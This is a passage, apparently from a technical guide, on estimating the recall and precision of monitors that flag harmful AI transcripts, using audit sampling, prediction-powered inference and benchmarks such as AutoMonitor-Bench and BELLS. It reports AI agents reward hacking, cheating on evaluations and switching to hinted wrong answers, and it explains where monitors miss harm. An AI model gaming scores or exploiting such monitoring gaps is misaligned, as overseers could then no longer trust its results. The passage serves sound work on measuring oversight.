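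Cronin and Vickers give a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan. The scan looks abnormal for 100 patients, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among patients who have a biopsy, the scan's recall (doctors call it sensitivity) is 50 out of 55, or 91%.

In 1983 Begg and Greenes proposed a correction, which applies the rates among verified patients to everyone with the same test result. Two thirds of the verified patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cases among all 100. One in eight of the verified patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies 50 cases among all 400. The corrected recall is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%. For a monitor, the formula is:

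recall = H_F / (H_F + H_U)

H_F is the number of flagged transcripts multiplied by the share of reviewed flagged transcripts that are harmful, and H_U is calculated the same way for unflagged transcripts. The correction assumes that only the test result influenced who was verified, or in Rubin's terms, that the labels are missing at random given the result. This assumption would fail if worrying symptoms had led doctors to order biopsies for patients with normal scans.

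*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests. An operator with two monitors could similarly estimate separate rates of harm for transcripts that both flag, only one flags, and neither flags.

The correction depends heavily on how many missed cases are found. If only 2 of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, rather than 5, the scan's corrected recall would have been 77%. It would have been 87% with 1 and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published research. A study of a test for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100%, but it had found no missed cases, and finding just one would have lowered the figure to 70%. The estimate from a heart disease study with 32 missed cases was much more stable. Its corrected recall was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases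 or 62% with 40.

### A random audit of unflagged transcripts

The operator in the running example has reviewed all the flagged transcripts, so H_F is exactly 400. Reviewers have read no unflagged transcripts, so H_U is unknown. To estimate H_U, the operator needs an *audit sample*, a set of transcripts that reviewers draw at random with known probabilities and read regardless of score. The correction's assumption then holds, because only chance determines which unflagged transcripts are read.

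The random slice of 5,000 in the previous section is one such sample. If it contains 3 harmful transcripts, each counting as 199, the operator estimates that the monitor missed 597 and that its recall is 400 / 997, or about 40%. This estimate happens to be almost exactly right, but the operator can't know that. With 3 harmful cases in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count is about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to between 123 and 1,745 missed cases and a recall between 19% and 76%.

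The same audit could easily have found a different number:

| Harmful transcripts found | Chance of this result | Estimated missed cases | Estimated recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 | 100% | 40% to 100% |
| 1 | 15% | 199 | 67% | 27% to 99% |
| 3 | 22% | 597 | 40% | 19% to 76% |
| 5 | 10% | 995 | 29% | 15% to 55% |

An operator who reported only the estimate could report a recall of 67% or 29% for the same monitor, depending on luck. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) discusses this problem for document searches in lawsuits, where the parties want to know how many relevant documents a search missed. Webber notes that errors in single-number estimates are most serious when the unretrieved part of a collection is large and contains few relevant documents. Unflagged traffic is also large, and little of it is harmful.

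Reading a larger share of the traffic helps only if reviewers find more of the cases the monitor missed. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease, and checked how often a 95% interval for the corrected AUC contained the true value. It did so only 77% of the time when doctors verified 10% of patients, mostly those with high test results, and 93% of the time when they verified 60%. When the 10% included more patients with low results, the rate rose to 93%, and when the 60% included hardly any, it fell to 67%.

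Repeating the audit makes the estimate more precise. If the operator audits 5,000 unflagged transcripts every month for a year, and each month resembles the example, reviewers will find about 36 harmful ones in 60,000. The interval for recall then narrows to between 33% and 49%. Pooling the months gives an average for the year, which could hide a recent drop in recall caused by a new kind of attack.

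### Stratified audits and low-scoring traffic

The previous section sampled middling-scoring and low-scoring transcripts separately. This is *stratified* sampling, and each group is a stratum. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021), which studies how to test classifiers on rare categories, notes that drawing from every stratum ensures that the sample covers all of them.

Suppose the 20,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores contain 450 of the 600 missed cases, and the other 975,000 contain 150. Reviewers read 2,500 from each group. In the high-scoring group, they read one in eight transcripts and should find about 56 harmful ones. Multiplying by 8 gives an estimate of 448 missed cases in that group, with a 95% interval from about 340 to 580.

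Reviewers will find an average of 0.4 harmful transcripts in the low-scoring group, and about two times in three they will find none. The natural estimate for this group is then zero, which puts the monitor's estimated recall at 400 / 848, or 47%. If they find one, it represents 390 transcripts, and the recall estimate drops to 32%.

If reviewers read n random transcripts and none is harmful, the rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here the upper limit is 0.12%, or 1,170 missed cases among the 975,000, almost eight times the true number.

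Adding the limits for the two groups gives between 340 and 1,750 missed cases and a recall between 19% and 54%, with at least 90% confidence. The random audit that found 3 harmful transcripts gave a recall between 19% and 76%. The stratified audit therefore gives much stronger evidence that the monitor misses many cases, because it lowers the upper limit on recall, but it does not raise the lower limit. The lower limit depends mainly on how many low-scoring transcripts reviewers read. Even if all 5,000 transcripts they read had been low-scoring and none had been harmful, up to 585 missed cases would still have been possible in that group.

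This makes high recall very hard to demonstrate when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor caught 400 harmful transcripts and missed none. To claim at least 90% recall, the operator would have to rule out more than 44 missed cases among the 995,000 unflagged transcripts. Reviewers would need to read about 67,000 of these, chosen at random, and find no harm. That is more than thirteen times as many as they can read in the example. An operator can make a narrower claim with much less work, such as an estimate of missed harm among the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts, as long as the claim is clearly limited to those.

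*Importance sampling* gives each transcript its own chance of selection, usually based on its score, rather than one chance for a whole stratum. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), on testing classifiers when one class is extremely rare, notes that researchers generally consider it better than stratified sampling at reducing variance. Like stratified sampling, though, it saves effort only where scores predict harm well. If a new kind of misuse gets scores near zero, the sample will seldom include it, and any case it does include will represent a very large number of transcripts.

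### Combining machine labels with an audit

A language model can read far more transcripts than people can, but as an earlier section showed, its mistakes tend to be concentrated in certain kinds of harm. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that treating predicted labels as real observations is invalid and leads researchers to report too many false findings. *Prediction-powered inference* instead uses predictions for all the traffic and a small sample of human labels to correct them. For an average such as the rate of harm, *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives this formula:

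estimate = λ × (average prediction on unread transcripts) + average of (human label − λ × prediction) on audited transcripts

The second term measures the error in the predictions and corrects for it. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the predictions, and setting λ = 0 gives an ordinary audit. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are biased.

Suppose a language model reads the 995,000 unflagged transcripts and labels 1,500 of them harmful. Of these, 420 are harmful and 1,080 are not, and the model misses another 180 harmful transcripts. An operator who trusted these labels would conclude that the monitor missed 1,500 harmful transcripts and had a recall of 21%. A random audit of 5,000 unflagged transcripts would contain, on average, 5.4 of the model's false alarms and 0.9 of its misses. With λ = 1, the correction subtracts 199 for each false alarm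 in the audit and adds 199 for each miss, which brings the average estimate down to the true figure of 600.

But this estimate has a standard deviation of about 500, compared with 345 for the audit without the language model. The predictions make the estimate less precise because the model mislabels 1,260 transcripts, while only 600 are harmful. When harm is this rare, yes-or-no predictions with λ = 1 help only if more than half of the transcripts the model labels harmful actually are harmful.

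A smaller λ avoids this problem. The best value here is about 0.28, the model's precision, and it lowers the standard deviation to about 310. In general, the best λ removes a share of the variance roughly equal to the model's precision times its recall, here 0.28 × 0.70, or about 20%. If the model had only 105 false alarms, its precision would be 80% and the best λ would remove about 56% of the variance. An audit of 5,000 would then give an estimate with the same variance as an ordinary audit of about 11,400. An operator would have to choose λ from earlier data or estimate it from the audit, and three harmful cases are too few to estimate it well.

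Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend the method to recall, the false positive rate and AUC. Their estimate of recall is:

recall = r_audit + ω × (r*_all − r*_audit)

Here r_audit is recall in the audit sample, calculated from the human labels. The terms r*_all and r*_audit are recall calculated from predicted probabilities instead of labels, for all transcripts and for the audited ones respectively. ω plays the same role as λ. If the audit sample happens to contain harm that looks unusually easy to detect, r*_audit will be higher than r*_all, and the formula lowers the estimate.

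With the best ω and a large enough sample, the variance is never greater than that of the audit alone. In simulations with 1,000 labelled cases, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But positive cases were far more common in those simulations than harm is in live traffic. In the running example, about 37% of random samples of 1,000 would contain no harmful transcripts, leaving recall undefined.

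Like inverse-probability weighting, the method requires every transcript to have some known chance of being labelled, so the 5,000 flagged transcripts can't provide the correction for unflagged ones. Zou and colleagues show that an analyst measuring a classifier's recall can use the classifier's own scores as the predictions, so a second model isn't strictly necessary. But the gain tends to be larger when the scores are close to the truth, and a monitor's scores are least reliable for the harm it missed.

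In the example, the operator can get a more precise estimate by using the language model's labels to choose which transcripts people read. Reviewers could read all 1,500 transcripts that the model labels harmful and a random 3,500 of the remaining 993,500. They would be certain to find the 420 missed cases in the first group, and the standard deviation of the estimated total would be about 226 instead of 310 for the same amount of reading.

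This approach can give a falsely precise estimate. The remaining transcripts include 180 harmful ones, but a random sample of 3,500 has about a 53% chance of including none of them. The usual formula for the standard error would then give zero, and the operator would report exactly 420 missed cases and a recall of 49%, with no uncertainty. The rule of three better reflects the uncertainty, since it shows that up to about 850 more cases could remain and recall could be as low as 24%.

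Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, found a failure of this kind in real data. Their method chooses cases to label one at a time, favours those a model is most uncertain about, and updates the model after each label. They tested it on eight datasets, including one of 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 (about 0.16%) were fraudulent. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time. This coverage was 82.0% and 63.4% for two other model-guided sampling methods, and 92.1% for uniform random sampling, both with and without predictions to adjust the estimate.

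Wu and colleagues think the cause was fraud that looked harmless. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 fraudulent transactions less than a 1% chance of being fraud, so methods guided by the model were less likely to select them. A sample with none of these 39 underestimates the amount of fraud and the uncertainty, so the interval is too low and too narrow. They did not test this explanation separately, but it is plausible because their method guarantees each transaction only half the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling, or about 1.25% here. A sample could easily contain none of the 39.

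On the other seven datasets, where positive cases were more common, all the methods' intervals had coverage close to 95%. The new method was more precise than uniform sampling without predictions on only five of these seven. For an operator with a base rate near 0.1%, the results favour choosing at least part of the audit sample uniformly at random and using intervals that remain valid when reviewers find few or no cases.

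### Mistakes by the people who do the audit

All these calculations treat the reviewers' judgements as correct. In an audit of unflagged traffic, even a small error rate can change the result a great deal. If reviewers wrongly judge one benign transcript in 2,000 to be harmful, an audit of 5,000 will contain about 2.5 such mistakes, which add about 500 nonexistent missed cases to the estimate. The operator can prevent most of these errors with little effort by having someone else check the few transcripts that reviewers call harmful.

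Overlooked harm is harder to correct, because it could be anywhere among the thousands of transcripts judged benign. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes the *prevalence effect*, in which people miss more positive cases when such cases are rare. Harmful transcripts are extremely rare in an audit of unflagged transcripts, at about one in every 1,700. If reviewers overlook a third of the harmful transcripts they read, they will find 2 on average instead of 3, and the operator will estimate the monitor's recall at about 50% when it is really 40%.

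Epping and Caplin ran an experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled cases were positive. They varied the share of positive cases among the practice cases, which have known answers and are used to give labellers feedback. They also varied whether labellers answered yes or no or gave a probability. They conclude that organisations can reduce missed cases by adjusting the mix of practice cases, asking for probabilities, and recalibrating the answers afterwards. An operator could adapt the first method by mixing known harmful transcripts into the audit queue and leaving them out of the count. The share of these transcripts that reviewers catch would also give a rough idea of how much the reviewers overlook.

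OpenAI's 2022 check of its annotators could not reveal all of their misses. For each category of content, Markov and colleagues had auditors re-examine 10 random items that annotators had labelled undesired, to catch false positives, and 10 that the current model scored above 50%, to estimate the annotators' recall. The second group excluded harmful items with lower scores, so the check could not show how many of those the annotators missed. Suppose half of all harmful items scored above 50%, and annotators recognised 90% of those but only 50% of the rest. Their true recall would be 70%, but the check would put it at about 90%.

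Ten items are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if all ten had been harmful and the annotators had labelled every one correctly, they could still have been missing up to 26% of such items. The team used the check to find categories that annotators were getting wrong and to retrain the annotators, and a small sample of likely mistakes is reasonable for that. To estimate annotators' recall over all traffic, auditors would also have had to re-examine some low-scoring items.

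## Test sets built from known harmful cases

Most operators cannot read enough transcripts for an audit to demonstrate high recall, so developers usually use two sets of transcripts to evaluate a monitor. They set the threshold on a sample of ordinary traffic. They then run the monitor on transcripts they already know to be harmful, because someone found them or the developers made them, and report the share it flags.

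### Setting the threshold on ordinary traffic

Setting the threshold this way requires no labels. Reviewers in the running example can read 5,000 transcripts in every million, or 0.5%, so the operator can run the monitor on 100,000 recent transcripts and set the threshold at the 500th highest score. Suppose the monitor then flags 140 of 200 known harmful transcripts, a recall of 70%. If recall were the same in live traffic and 0.1% of transcripts were harmful, precision would be 0.7 × 0.001 / 0.005 = 14%, using the formula from the first section with the share of traffic flagged as the denominator. If only 0.01% were harmful, precision would be 1.4%.

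In 2025, members of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, tried this method on a classifier for agents that knowingly break their developers' rules. The classifier, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, rated each transcript from 1 to 100. The ordinary set had about 3,000 transcripts: 2,000 chatbot conversations, 471 runs by agents with an honest task, and 526 runs from a dataset by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates frontier models. METR lacked ground truth for checking its own monitors, so it had built the dataset to provide some. The 526 runs included 26 known cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

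The team chose a threshold at which the classifier flagged 3 of the 3,000 transcripts, or 0.1%. Recall at that threshold ranged from 0% to 85% across sets of harmful transcripts. It was 7% on the reward-hacking cases and also low on constructed cases of sabotage in software infrastructure, which the team considered high-stakes.

The 7% is partly due to how the team set the threshold. It allowed only 3 flags in the ordinary set, which contained 26 known harmful cases, so even a perfect classifier could have caught no more than 12% of them. The actual classifier caught 2, or 8%. A classifier can achieve high recall only if it flags at least as many transcripts as are harmful.

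Three flags are also too few to fix a threshold precisely. On new traffic of the same kind, the share flagged could range from about 0.02% to 0.24%, or 200 to 2,400 flags per million. If the team had used the 100th highest score among 100,000 transcripts, the range would have been about 0.08% to 0.12%. The classifier's whole-number scores made the problem worse, because moving the threshold by one point could greatly change the number of flags. The team acknowledges that its mix of ordinary transcripts was somewhat arbitrary and that another mix would have changed both the threshold and the recall. An operator with live traffic can avoid having to choose a mix by setting the threshold on that traffic.

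### Cases that someone managed to find or imagine

A test set can contain only the harmful cases that someone has noticed or thought to construct. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) shows how much the known cases can depend on the search method. METR searched runs by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for unusually high scores and, separately, used a language model to look for suspicious behaviour. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people reviewed the results. Of the five real cases identified, two were found by both methods, two only by the language model, and one only by the score search.

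The language model's recall would be 100% if it were tested on the four cases from its own search, and 67% if it were tested on the three cases from the score method. The second figure is fairer, and it would estimate the model's recall on all cases if the two methods had worked independently. The model's four finds would then imply 4 / 0.67 = 6 cases in total, including one that neither method found. But the methods probably aren't independent, because some cheating is hard for any method to detect, so the true total may be higher. The five cases found between them are also far too few for a reliable estimate.

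Recall in live traffic depends on how common each kind of harm is:

live recall = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

Here s₁ is the first kind's share of all harm, and r₁ is the monitor's recall on that kind. A test set can provide an estimate of recall for each kind it includes, if the examples are typical. It can't show how common each kind is, and it contains no examples of kinds that nobody has found or imagined.

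In the earlier example with 500 cases of phishing and 500 of login misuse, the old monitor caught 72% of the phishing and 8% of the login misuse, so its live recall was 40%. If it caught the same share of each kind in a new collection with nine cases of phishing for every one of login misuse, its recall there would be about 66%. Kinds of harm missing from the test set add more uncertainty. If the kinds in a test set make up 80% of all harm and the monitor catches 70% of those, live recall could be anywhere from 56% to 76%. The operator would need to audit live traffic just to learn the 80% figure.

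Test sets built from known harmful cases are useful for finding a monitor's weaknesses. If a monitor misses most of a set of obvious cases at a threshold the operator could use in practice, it has a real weakness, however common such cases are. The sets can also help compare two monitors that flag the same share of ordinary traffic, as long as neither was used to select the harmful cases.

### Flags that reviewers cannot decide

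The team from the UK AI Security Institute also read the ordinary transcripts that its classifier flagged. At the 0.1% setting, it judged two of the three flags correct and one ambiguous. At a looser setting of about 1%, it dropped one flagged transcript because of missing data and judged the other 25. It found 6 true cases, 5 false alarms and 14 ambiguous cases. Precision depends heavily on how one counts those 14:

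| Ambiguous flags | Calculation | Precision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as benign | 6 / 25 | 24% | 9% to 45% |
| Dropped | 6 / 11 | 55% | 23% to 83% |
| Counted as harmful | 20 / 25 | 80% | 59% to 93% |

The intervals cover only the chance error from sampling 25 flags, not the choice between the rows, which matters at least as much. Dropping the ambiguous flags assumes that they are harmful at the same rate as the flags reviewers could decide. That is doubtful, since reviewers can usually decide the clearest cases.

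More reading might not have settled many of the 14. Most were users' attempts to jailbreak a chatbot, code that could serve both good and bad purposes, or invented answers to test tasks. The first two kinds seem hard to judge mainly because of how misconduct is defined, so a clearer written definition could help. It would not help with the invented answers, because reviewers would have to know whether the model was deliberately deceiving anyone or had just made a mistake, and the transcript may not contain that information.

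The team considered limiting a test to cases that ten experts all call unambiguous. This would give more reliable labels, but the results would apply only to obvious misconduct. A monitor could score well on such a test and still be poor at telling a deliberate failure from an honest one.

The precision figures also depend on the unusually large amount of known harm in the ordinary set, because all six true cases came from METR's dataset. If those six were among the dataset's 26 known cases, the classifier's recall on the 26 was 23%. If the base rate were 0.1%, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be about 3% with the ambiguous flags counted as benign and 12% with them excluded.

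A similar choice affected a capability test in June 2026. METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The evaluators detected cheating more often than in any public model they had tested with the same basic set-up, and the result depended heavily on how they scored it. According to R&D World, the estimates were:

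| Runs with cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failures, the standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Dropped | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. The evaluators had the runs and the scores, but whether a score obtained by cheating should count was contested, and collecting more labels would not have settled it. Dropping these runs did create missing data. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that some of the most informative tasks lost data, which helps to explain the very wide interval. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

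Fixing a rule in advance, such as counting cheating as failure, prevents a developer from choosing the most flattering number afterwards. But readers still need the results under other rules to see how much the number depends on the rule.

### Balanced benchmarks and rare harm

Many published tests contain equal numbers of harmful and benign cases. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour and 1,505 benign examples. The misbehaviour included unsafe code, answers changed to agree with a misleading hint, and attempts to exploit flaws in a task's instructions or scoring. The paper reports the *miss rate* (1 minus recall) and the *false alarm rate* (the false positive rate). Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false alarm rates (correlation −0.54).

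The paper gives exact figures for four of the models. The table below uses their rates when they only had to answer yes or no, and applies them to a million transcripts of which 1,000 are harmful.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Precision if half are harmful | Flags per million at 0.1% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 67% | 320,320 | 0.20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 67% | 410,420 | 0.20% |
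| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 70% | 360,490 | 0.24% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 64% | 390,310 | 0.18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, would flag 850 of the 1,000 harmful transcripts and 36% (359,640) of the 999,000 benign ones. Its precision would be 850 / 360,490, or about one harmful transcript in every 424 flags. Reviewers would have 72 times as many flags as they can read, and a flagged transcript would be only about 2.4 times as likely to be harmful as a randomly chosen one.

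Asking the models to quote evidence for their verdicts didn't solve this. It lowered Gemini's miss rate to 7% but raised its false alarm rate to 58%. At the 0.1% base rate, that would reduce precision to 0.16%.

These calculations are probably too pessimistic about live traffic. Each benign example in the benchmark is paired with a misbehaving one for the same task, and many involve a harmful request or a misleading hint. Ordinary traffic is mostly much easier cases, such as requests for recipes, so its false alarm rate should be lower, though the benchmark can't measure by how much. The models tested were also relatively cheap, and newer ones may do better.

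In the running example, a monitor with 85% recall can wrongly flag at most 4,150 benign transcripts per million and still fit the review queue, a false positive rate of about 0.42%. The benchmark has too few benign examples to measure such a low rate well. A monitor with that rate would raise about six false alarms on the 1,505 benign examples. A monitor that raised none could still have a true rate as high as 0.2%, or about 2,000 false alarms per million. Ordinary traffic is therefore better for setting the threshold, since the operator can use hundreds of thousands of transcripts without labelling them.

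Yang and colleagues also show that testing on familiar kinds of misbehaviour can be misleading. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, as a monitor using examples of unsafe code. On new examples of unsafe code, its miss rate fell from 59% to zero and its false alarm rate from 29% to 3%. But on coding tasks where a model exploited flaws in the scoring or instructions, the monitor's miss rate rose from 49% to 86%. A developer who tested only on unsafe code would have missed this and concluded that the monitor was nearly perfect. The false alarm rate on the exploitation tasks also fell, from 35% to 6%, so part of the change was that the monitor became less likely to flag anything that didn't resemble its training examples. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, showed the same pattern.

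### Tests that a model helped to label

As the scheming monitors showed, test labels from a language model can inflate the scores of monitors that make the same mistakes. The risk is greatest when developers test the model that supplied the labels. A better model also scores lower than it should, because recognising harm that the labeller missed counts as a false alarm.

BELLS, a benchmark for systems that detect misuse, may have this problem. For *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) collected 330 benign, 330 borderline and 330 harmful prompts, and made more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. GPT-4 supplied the initial labels, then two human experts reviewed them and had to agree on the borderline and harmful ones. The researchers warn that GPT-4 may have "a slight advantage" as a result, and that some bias may remain despite the human review.

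GPT-4 came first, with a score of 0.926 ± 0.020, ahead of Grok 2 with 0.896 ± 0.036. Half of the score depends on the false positive rate for benign prompts. The other half depends equally on detection of plain harmful prompts and of jailbreaks:

score = ¼ × jailbreak detection + ¼ × plain detection + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

GPT-4 wrongly flagged 1.5% of the benign prompts and Grok 2 flagged 7.2%. This difference accounts for about 0.029 of the 0.030 gap between their scores, and detection rates account for the rest. GPT-4's lead therefore comes almost entirely from the benign prompts, where its own labels could help it most. If it had wrongly flagged about 20 more of the 330 benign prompts, the two models would have tied.

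The lead may still be real. DeepSeek V3 did not label the prompts and had an even lower false positive rate, 0.7%, so a low rate was possible without labelling them. The main finding of Mariaccia and colleagues, that general-purpose models beat specialised detectors, also doesn't depend on GPT-4. Five other general-purpose models scored higher than every specialised detector, but some of the margins were small. For example, Mistral Large scored 0.825 ± 0.037 and the best specialised detector scored 0.820 ± 0.075.

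Yang and colleagues reduced this risk for one part of AutoMonitor-Bench by taking the labels from answer keys. GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses in that part, but a response counted as misbehaviour only if the model had answered correctly without a misleading hint and switched to the hinted wrong answer when given one. GPT-4o-mini was also one of the monitors tested, but writing test material gave it no obvious advantage, since it missed 29% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 24%.

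Another part of the benchmark, covering questions about harmful topics, used a weaker source of labels. The researchers took pairs of answers that people had compared in an earlier project and used those preferences to label one answer benign and the other misbehaviour. But a preference shows only which answer someone thought was better. Both answers could be acceptable, or both harmful, and a monitor that classified them correctly would then be marked wrong on one of them.

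### What a test report should state

A report should state where each label came from and give results separately for each source. Suppose the 200 known harmful transcripts from the start of this section came from three sources:

| Source of the harmful label | Cases | Flagged | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, reading the old monitor's flags | 120 | 108 | 90% | 83% to 95% |
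| Reports from banks and victims | 50 | 23 | 46% | 32% to 61% |
| Examples written by the developers | 30 | 9 | 30% | 15% to 49% |
| Total | 200 | 140 | 70% | 63% to 76% |

The 70% total depends mainly on how many cases came from the old monitor, which selected transcripts that a similar monitor can easily detect. The interval for the total doesn't reflect this because it allows only for chance and assumes the mix of sources is correct. Recall is 46% on the outside reports, which are independent of the old monitor but over-represent harm that victims notice.

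An average across categories also depends on how much weight each category gets. BELLS has 30 plain harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, although real misuse is unlikely to be divided so evenly. In AutoMonitor-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1%, 33% and 10% of cases in the three main categories. Weighting these equally gives an average of about 15%, and weighting them by category size gives about 14%, but the reported overall miss rate is 17%. The paper must have combined the results in some other way, and a reader would need to know the method before comparing the figure with one from another test.

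An evaluation report should state how many cases were undecided, as well as the rule for handling them, because the excluded share can be large. The BELLS score, for instance, omits the borderline prompts, which were a third of the original 990, although Mariaccia and colleagues report results for them separately. If handling undecided cases differently could change the conclusion, the report should give the result under each method, as in the example with 14 ambiguous flags.

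Failures to return a verdict need the same care. Mariaccia and colleagues left out Meta's LLaMA chat models because the ones they tried failed to answer the yes-or-no question more than half the time. This was reasonable for a comparison of working classifiers, and they disclosed it. For a monitor in live use, the report should count failures the way the live system handles them. Suppose the monitor in the table failed on 20 of the 200 harmful transcripts and flagged 140 of the other 180. Recall is 70% if the live system lets failed transcripts pass, and 80% if it sends them to reviewers. Excluding the failed transcripts gives 78%, which is wrong in both cases.

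Reports that give precision should state the base rate it depends on. They should also give recall and the false positive rate so that readers can recalculate precision for their own traffic. If the developers set the threshold on ordinary transcripts, readers also need to know how many transcripts they used, where the transcripts came from and how many the monitor flagged.

Every rate needs a confidence interval, including rates of 0% and 100%. GPT-4 flagged all 30 BELLS prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a detector that misses 9% of such prompts would also flag all 30 about one time in 17. The intervals should also account for cases that are not independent. If the 30 examples written by the developers were versions of only three scenarios, an interval that treated them as 30 independent cases would be much too narrow.
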